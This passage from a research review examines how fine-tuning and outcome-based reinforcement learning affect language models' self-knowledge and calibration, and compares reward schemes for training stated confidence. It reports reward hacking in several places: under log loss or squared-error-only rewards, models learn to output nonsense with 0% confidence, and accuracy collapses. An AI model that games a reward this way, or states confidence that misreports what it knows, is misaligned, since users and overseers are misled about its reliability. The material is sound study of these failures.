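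Supervised fine-tuning, with no outcome reward, can also produce a gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much less likely to respond that it couldn't answer a question. They then probed its activations on FalseQA, a dataset that includes many questions with false premises. Probes refit to the fine-tuned model separated answerable from unanswerable questions well in every layer. Probes from the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one, so in this case the information was still encoded in mostly the same way.

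Shi and colleagues' second argument is that the model recovered quickly. Its honesty score rose sharply after only 60 updates on examples that taught it to say "I don't know", which they take as a sign that fine-tuning had damaged the expression of self-knowledge but not the self-knowledge itself. They also developed a repair that returns about a fifth of the model's parameters to their original values, with a small correction, and needs only 256 examples.

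Their scores on FalseQA suggest that the repair mostly changed how readily the model refused. Its F1 score, which combines how many unanswerable questions the model refuses with how often its refusals are correct, rose from 57 to 68. But if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 67. Under the same assumption, the published figures imply these refusal rates:

| | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | d′ |
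|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on HotpotQA | 50% | 26% | 0.62 |
| After the repair | 89% | 71% | 0.66 |

The model refused far more often but was hardly better at choosing when to refuse. This supports the view that fine-tuning had mainly moved the criterion, but it also means the model still made little use of the information the probes had found. The repair did make the model more selective on the four other tests, where the average gap between refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 33 to 49 percentage points.

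Laubrock's study of human and AI texts helps locate such a change. Before post-training, Apertus 1.5 8B could tell summaries of textbook chapters apart to some extent, with a d′ of 0.43 for its answers. After SFT this fell to −0.04. Laubrock then replaced some of the fine-tuned model's activations halfway through the network with those of the pretrained model. Doing this at the summary's tokens made almost no difference, but doing it at the tokens after the summary, which contain the question, raised d′ to 0.41. By that depth, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text to answer the question, although in the lower layers the representation of the text had also contributed.

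One of Laubrock's comparisons isolates the effect of outcome reward by using published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from each stage of training, the last of which is RLVR. On the same summaries, the d′ of the model's answers was −0.12 after pretraining, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RLVR. Nearly all of the change came from SFT, and RLVR did not add to it.

Post-training sometimes improved how models used information they already represented. Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations, but several pretrained models' answers didn't reflect it until after post-training. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. The model became better at judging whether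 a human or an AI had written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages became worse than chance. Probe results for the texts themselves changed little, so a small amount of data was enough to change how the model used what it represented.

The information did not always survive intact. In the version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length, the d′ of probes at the position where the answer forms fell by 0.41 on newspaper articles and 0.70 on textbook summaries. The probes were refit, so a change in the signal's direction does not fully explain the loss. The d′ of the model's own answers about newspaper articles also fell, from 0.60 to 0.04. Most of that fall had happened by the end of SFT, when d′ was 0.08, before DPO and outcome reward. On the summaries, whether the answers improved or got worse depended on the format of the prompt. Probes at the tokens of the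 text transferred between the pretrained and final models with little loss, so the damage was mostly close to the output.

### When training changes what the model knows

In all these experiments, the facts that the probe had to detect stayed the same. A Datalog goal is either derivable or not, whatever the model has learned. But training can change the facts that self-knowledge is about. It may enable a model to answer a question it previously could not, and a signal that survived training unchanged would then be out of date.

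Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied this problem with supervised fine-tuning. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". To find where the judgment forms, they corrupted the words that name the subject of a question and restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the network recovered the judgment most. This held for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

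Earlier work had found that models recall facts about one third of the way through their layers. The order suggests that the model judges its knowledge after retrieving something, which would fit the view that people infer what they know from what comes to mind. Fu and colleagues do not regard this order as proof of a separate mechanism like the human one. Layers near the output can also strongly affect any yes-or-no answer because fewer steps follow them.

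They then taught seven models new facts by SFT, without training the judgment. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the judgment fell in six. Some of this fall is inevitable if the judgment stays the same while the knowledge grows. Suppose a model perfectly separates 50 questions it can answer from 50 it can't, and then learns the answers to 25 more. If it still says "yes" only to the original 50, its AUROC drops from 1 to 0.83. The fourth column of the table applies the same reasoning to the real models, assuming that they forgot nothing and that the newly learned questions had scores typical of questions they used to get wrong.

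| Model | Accuracy | AUROC before | AUROC expected from unchanged judgments | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.517 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.525 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.683 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.698 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.793 |
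| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.634 |

Out-of-date judgments could explain most of the fall in the 7B and 32B Qwen models. They can't explain the fall in the 3B model, whose judgments became almost useless. The two smallest models' judgments were close to chance from the start, so they could not get much worse. The 14B model improved slightly, so its judgments must have adjusted to some extent.

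A separate update of Qwen2.5 7B did more damage. Its accuracy on the TriviaQA questions used for training rose from 68% to 87%, while the AUROC of its judgments on them fell from 0.70 to 0.46. If the judgments had not changed, the AUROC would have been about 0.66. On new questions, AUROC fell to 0.52 and accuracy fell from 67% to 55%.

After further SFT on the judgment itself, all seven models had a higher AUROC than before they learned the new facts, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. The models could therefore learn to judge what they now knew, but learning the facts did not teach them to do so.

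Reasoning can also make the judgment firmer. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B solve mathematics problems, interrupted it at various points and asked whether it could solve the problem. As the reasoning went on, the probability of "yes" moved towards 1 on the problems where its final judgment was "yes" and towards 0 on the others. Early judgments also predicted the final judgment less reliably than later ones did. This doesn't show that the judgments became more accurate, because a model that grew more certain of a wrong solution would produce the same pattern.

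### Facts that outcome reward makes recallable

Outcome reward can also change what a model recalls, though none of Fu and colleagues' results above involved it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, which the models had to answer directly, without reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training data, yet accuracy on Natural Questions still rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo 2 and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5. Accuracy hardly changed on SimpleQA, where the models were rarely right to begin with.

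To see which questions the models improved on, the researchers took those that each model had answered wrongly and sampled 128 more answers to each from the model as it was before training. If 9 to 16 of the samples were right, the trained model answered the question correctly about 52% of the time. If none were right, it answered correctly 6–13% of the time. A model that failed all 128 times may still have been able to produce the answer, since an answer with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from 128 samples more than half the time.

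With 256 samples per question, the original models could usually produce the facts that the trained models gave on the first attempt. Outcome reward had therefore mostly made stored facts easier to recall. Questions whose correct answers never appeared in 128 samples made up 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. During training, the model occasionally answered one of these questions correctly, and GRPO then reinforced that answer.

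If a model's judgments of what it knows stayed tied to what it could recall before training, it would say that it couldn't answer questions it now gets right. That would make it underconfident, whereas the usual worry about outcome reward is overconfidence. But its judgments might instead become more accurate. Outcome reward mostly brings out facts that the model already stores, while SFT can teach it new ones. If the original model had some sense of knowing an answer that it couldn't produce, as people do when a word is on the tip of their tongue, training would bring its answers into line with that sense.

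These results don't show which of these happens, because Yang and colleagues scored the models' answers but not their confidence. Yu and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment comes closest to answering this. Outcome reward made Llama more accurate on questions it answered from memory, and agreement between its answers became a better guide to which were right. That is encouraging, but the result is an average over all questions, most of which the model could either answer already or still couldn't answer after training. The experiment also measured agreement between answers rather than the model's own judgment of whether it knows.

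A direct test would start with questions that a model failed in all 128 samples before outcome-based training. After training, the model would be able to answer some of them but not others. If its self-assessment had kept up with this change, it would claim to know the answers to the first group more often than those to the second, and a refit probe would separate the two groups. A frozen probe would be unreliable on its own, because researchers would have fitted it before training, when the correct label for both groups was "unknown".

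## Rewards that train self-assessment

Outcome reward does not score self-assessment, so an obvious remedy is a reward that does. Researchers have tried several such rewards, and most work to some degree. If a little extra training makes a model's confidence informative again, the network may have had that information all along. That inference is risky, though, because a model can become well calibrated without learning which of its answers are wrong.

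### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence, from 0 to 1, after each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the outcome reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − *c*)²

reward for a wrong answer = −*c*²

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

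*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *c* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so truthful confidence is best. The first term rises with *p*, so an answer that is more likely to be right still gets a higher expected reward. The table gives the expected reward for a hasty answer with a 0.3 chance of being right and a careful one with a 0.8 chance.

| Chance of being right | States 0% | States 30% | States 80% | States 100% |
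|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The reward needs the point for correctness. With the squared error alone, a model that reported its confidence truthfully would earn −0.21 for the hasty answer and −0.16 for the careful one, but it would earn 0 for deliberate nonsense with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

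They prove that adding the point removes this temptation for some scoring rules but not for others. At any stated confidence, being right must not cost more than one point extra in calibration penalty. With squared error the extra cost is (1 − *c*)² − *c*², or 1 − 2*c*, which never exceeds 1. Log loss has no such limit. At 1% confidence, it charges 4.61 for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one, so the model loses by being right. Truthful confidence then earns

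*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The expected reward is 0.30 for the careful answer but −0.31 for the hasty one. A model with only a 0.3 chance of being correct would get a higher expected reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under log loss, truthful confidence is still the best choice for any given answer, but the answer most likely to be correct is no longer always the best one to give.

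Models do not always learn to exploit this loophole. Damani and colleagues saw no collapse with log loss on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error. Tan and colleagues did see a collapse with log loss when they trained Qwen2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions with some of the source paragraphs removed. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21% with outcome reward, 20% with the RLCR reward and 2% with log loss. Doubling the weight on the squared error also breaks the one-point limit, and doing so cut accuracy on those questions to 10%.

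### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, starting from the pretrained model. Each cell gives the result for outcome reward first and RLCR second.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | three mathematics sets | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
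| Mathematics | five other sets | 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model did not reach an ECE of 0.03 simply by stating 62% every time. Still, the individual ratings add only modest information. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for a constant 62%. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved the calibration error but left it large, and the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

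RLCR also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered more than the analysis. On HotpotQA, the outcome-trained model had an ECE of 0.34 even with the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without any analysis.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR adds its two scores, so the confidence score also affects the reasoning and the answer. Ma and colleagues object to this because they believe accuracy and calibration pull the parameters in opposing directions. However, their proof holds only if accuracy is constant. Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), keeps the scores separate.

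The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. The checker grades the answers, and each response gets its usual GRPO advantage, which a mask restricts to the reasoning and answer tokens. The confidence has its own reward, the negative of the distance between the stated number and a target. GRPO turns this into a second advantage, which the mask restricts to the confidence tokens. The model therefore gains nothing by answering badly to make a low confidence look accurate.

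The target combines the response's own result with the accuracy of its group. If 5 of 8 responses are right, the group's accuracy is 0.625, and with equal weights the target is 0.81 for each right response and 0.31 for each wrong one. Ma and colleagues include the group because a single result is a noisy measure of the model's chance of success.

The group's accuracy also partly corrects a flaw in the reward. Tan and colleagues point out that the distance is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, a confidence of 0.6 differs from the outcome (0 or 1) by 0.48 on average, while a confidence of 1 differs by only 0.40. A target based only on individual results would therefore encourage extreme confidence.

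Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on Qwen3-8B with five mathematics tests. The average ECE of the model's stated confidence was 0.435 before training, 0.372 after outcome reward and 0.128 after DCPO. It was 0.139 after RLCR, so separating the rewards made little difference to calibration, though it made more difference to discrimination. On MATH-500, for example, AUROC was 0.86 with DCPO and 0.78 with RLCR. ECE was 0.138 with individual results alone and 0.209 with group accuracy alone, so the flaw in the reward did little harm in practice.

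### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowers accuracy, while Damani and colleagues report that it does not. In the mathematics tests, average accuracy was 60.4% with outcome reward, 56.5% with RLCR and 60.8% with DCPO. But the model trained with outcome reward only had to answer. When it also had to state its confidence, its accuracy was 57.4%, which cuts its lead over RLCR from 3.9 points to 0.9. DCPO was the most accurate of the three when all of them had to state their confidence.

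RLCR's losses were also confined to the two AIME tests, where it scored 7.2 and 4.2 points below the outcome-trained model that stated its confidence. On the other three tests it scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the losses could be noise, but RLCR's reward formula gives a reason to expect them. At a stated confidence *c*, the reward is 2*c* higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Once a model has learned to state 10% on a hard problem, solving it adds only 0.2 to the reward, compared with 1.8 on a problem where it states 90%. With outcome reward, solving either problem adds 1. DCPO avoids this because the reasoning tokens always get the full outcome reward.

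Results from Tan and colleagues, who split three of their test sets by difficulty, weakly support this explanation. On the hardest questions, models trained with the RLCR reward scored 0.7 to 2.1 points below those trained with outcome reward. On the easiest, the difference ranged from 2.0 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

Other comparisons mostly found a small drop in accuracy or none. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the model that Ma and colleagues used, on HotpotQA and got 62.7% accuracy with outcome reward and 61.8% with RLCR. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) ran both methods as baselines on eight tests. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% with outcome reward and 57.4% with RLCR, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% and 64.2%.

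Yu and colleagues found less favourable results. Averaged over four question sets, RLCR scored 4.4 points lower than outcome reward for Llama and 3.3 points lower for Mistral, but 1.8 points higher for Qwen. They scored RLCR on a single answer and outcome reward on 16 samples, so the comparison is not exact. In programming, Ma and colleagues found that RLCR solved 26.7% of one set of problems, compared with 32.0% for outcome reward and 31.4% for DCPO.

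The loss in accuracy therefore seems to be about a point in most cases and several points in some. When Ma and colleagues tested separation directly by merging DCPO's two rewards, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. But the merged reward still used the distance, so the result doesn't show that RLCR's squared error does the same harm.

### Training the agreement between answers

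Yu and colleagues make the more basic objection that methods such as RLCR calibrate only "a reporting interface" and not the model's underlying uncertainty. When they trained a Llama model with RLCR, its stated confidence in a fixed answer was unstable, and often differed between responses that gave the same answer in different words.

Some of this variation is legitimate, since one chain of reasoning may support an answer better than another. Damani and colleagues also found less instability in their own model, whose confidence usually changed little when they resampled its analysis of a fixed answer 16 times. Stronger support for the objection comes from Yu and colleagues' three models, where RLCR's stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.70, while agreement between answers had already reached 0.74 to 0.79 before any training. Agreement has the advantage of drawing on 16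 samples, but the stated confidence evidently did not reflect all the information in them.

Their own method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), rewards right answers for agreeing with the rest of the group and wrong answers for disagreeing, without having the model state its confidence. Suppose the model answers the question about Australia's capital eight times, giving Canberra four times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. With equal weights on correctness and agreement, the rewards are as follows:

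| Answer | Others that agree | Reward for agreement or disagreement | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Sydney | 2 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Melbourne | 0 of 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average total is 1.11, so the update makes Canberra more likely and discourages Sydney more than Melbourne. Outcome reward would treat the two wrong answers alike. CSR also provides a training signal on questions the model always fails, where outcome reward provides none. If all eight answers are wrong, CSR favours the rarer ones, which stops the model from settling on one mistake.

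Here too, the reward needs a term for correctness. Without it, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because varied wrong answers were enough to earn a high reward.

With both parts, CSR did better than outcome reward in all three models. Averaged over four question sets, ECE was 0.11 instead of 0.19 for Llama, 0.11 instead of 0.26 for Qwen and 0.13 instead of 0.21 for Mistral. AUROC was 0.06 to 0.09 higher. CSR also did better on the three sets that the models had not trained on, and in 23 of 24 comparisons that used four other ways of scoring the samples. Average accuracy stayed within 2 points of outcome reward, though Llama lost about a third of its gain on HotpotQA.

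The objection about interfaces also applies to CSR. If a model has learned to vary its answers when it is likely to be wrong, that variation is also a trained signal, and a user who sees only one answer gets no warning from it. But to vary its answers on the right questions, the model must be using something that predicts its errors.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

Agreement among a model's samples can also be the target for stated confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give each sentence a confidence that matches how consistently their own samples support it. The paper calls this faithful calibration. Unlike ordinary calibration, it requires 100% confidence when all of a model's samples repeat the same mistake.

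Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), adds a judgment about the confidence ratings themselves. After each response, the model predicts what share of its ratings are faithful. If the response is more faithful than the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by

2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three of four ratings are faithful, a prediction of 0.75 doubles this part of the advantage, and a prediction of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75, so the multiplier depends only weakly on the self-judgment. A model that always predicted 0.5 would always get a multiplier of at least 1.75, so some of the benefit may come from the extra weight on faithfulness.

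With RLMF, average faithfulness over ten datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The same rewards without the multiplier gave 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. The claim that RLMF beats "standard RL" by up to 63% compares Qwen's 0.83 with its 0.51, so "standard RL" there means the same rewards without the multiplier, not outcome reward. After SFT to teach the format, the reinforcement learning used only 2,000 questions from PopQA, but faithfulness also improved on mathematics and science.

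Models can therefore learn to report their own consistency quite generally, but this alone would not undo the effects of sharpening. If outcome reward has led a model to give the same wrong answer to a question every time, a model that reports its consistency accurately will express high confidence in that answer. Liu and colleagues counter this by also rewarding the model for matching its confidence to correctness.

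### A confidence target in the prompt

Training with an error penalty normally fixes how confident a model must be to answer. He et al. instead trained models to follow a threshold set by the user. The prompt gives a target *t*, such as 0.9, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than *t*. Wrong answers receive Kalai et al.'s penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), and abstaining scores 0.

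An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, with the model making about as many errors whatever the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The penalty for each wrong answer is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9. If two of eight responses abstain and six are wrong, the division gives abstaining an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58 at both targets, so training does little to make the model behave differently at the two targets. Without the division, abstaining gets +0.75 at the lower target and +6.75 at the higher one. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division removed most of the signal that distinguished the targets.

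Removing it let the large penalties at high targets dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards at those targets. This scaling leaves the best decision unchanged.

The method worked on a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the highest target. On SimpleQA, it missed its targets by an average of 38 points. With the target set to zero, it answered about as accurately as a model trained with outcome reward.

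This resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, in which people withheld more answers when the penalty for errors was higher. A single set of parameters can support many criteria for when to answer. He and colleagues also compared their 30-billion-parameter model with an RLCR model that answered only when its stated confidence reached the target. When the two models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar, as one would expect if abstention and stated confidence drew on the same information about correctness.

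### Was the signal there all along?

The usual argument that the information survived is that self-assessment recovers quickly, since connecting existing information to an output should take less training than learning to detect errors from scratch. Shi, Zhao and Song's instruction-tuned models often learned to decline unanswerable problems within 50 updates, and CSR cut Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA from about 0.30 to 0.13 in 4,000 examples. But a model can also quickly learn a simple new habit, such as always stating its average accuracy, which lowers ECE without improving discrimination. Speed is therefore good evidence only when discrimination recovers too, and even then it would need to be compared with how quickly the model learns a similar skill it never had.

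Results on untrained tasks are more informative. A model might learn from HotpotQA to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing, which would not help it on a mathematics problem. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR training on HotpotQA gave an AUROC of 0.68 on six other datasets, compared with 0.58 for a separate classifier trained to grade the outcome-trained model's solutions. Training on mathematics transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.60.

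In another of their runs, the model earned half a point for saying "I don't know", and the reward never scored its stated confidence. When the researchers later told this model to answer every question, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 on HotpotQA and 0.59 on the other sets, compared with 0.50 on both for the model trained with outcome reward. Learning when to abstain had apparently improved the model's stated confidence as well. The transfer found with CSR and RLMF also suggests that models learn a general signal rather than a rule tied to one dataset.

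However, the researchers didn't start any of these runs from a model they had already trained with outcome reward. RLCR and the runs with explicit targets started from pretrained models, while DCPO, CSR and RLMF started from models that had been through other post-training. Their success shows that a model can learn or keep a usable signal while it is rewarded for self-assessment, but not what remains of that signal after training on correctness alone.

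Ma and colleagues argue that little of the model's sense of what it knows remains after outcome-based training. They fitted a classifier to their outcome-trained model and got an average AUROC of only 0.575, which they take as a sign that training had distorted the model's internal representations. But the classifier used statistics of the token probabilities, not activations. The model's own token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.749, so the classifier missed information that was available.

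Damani and colleagues started one run from an outcome-trained model, using the squared error to train only its analysis and confidence, not its answers. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, about what a constant confidence of 62% would give. The model had learned how often it was right overall, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. RLCR from the pretrained model reached an AUROC of 0.69, which makes it look as if outcome reward had destroyed the signal.

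The comparison can't establish that, because the two runs also differed in their rewards and in which tokens they trained. Training from both starting points with the full RLCR reward, for the same number of updates, would isolate the effect of the starting point. The outcome-trained model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions, which is direct evidence that it still had useful information. Damani and colleagues suggest that its outputs may have become too uniform for further reinforcement learning to work well. If it nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%, training would have had few lower values to reinforce on the questions it got wrong.
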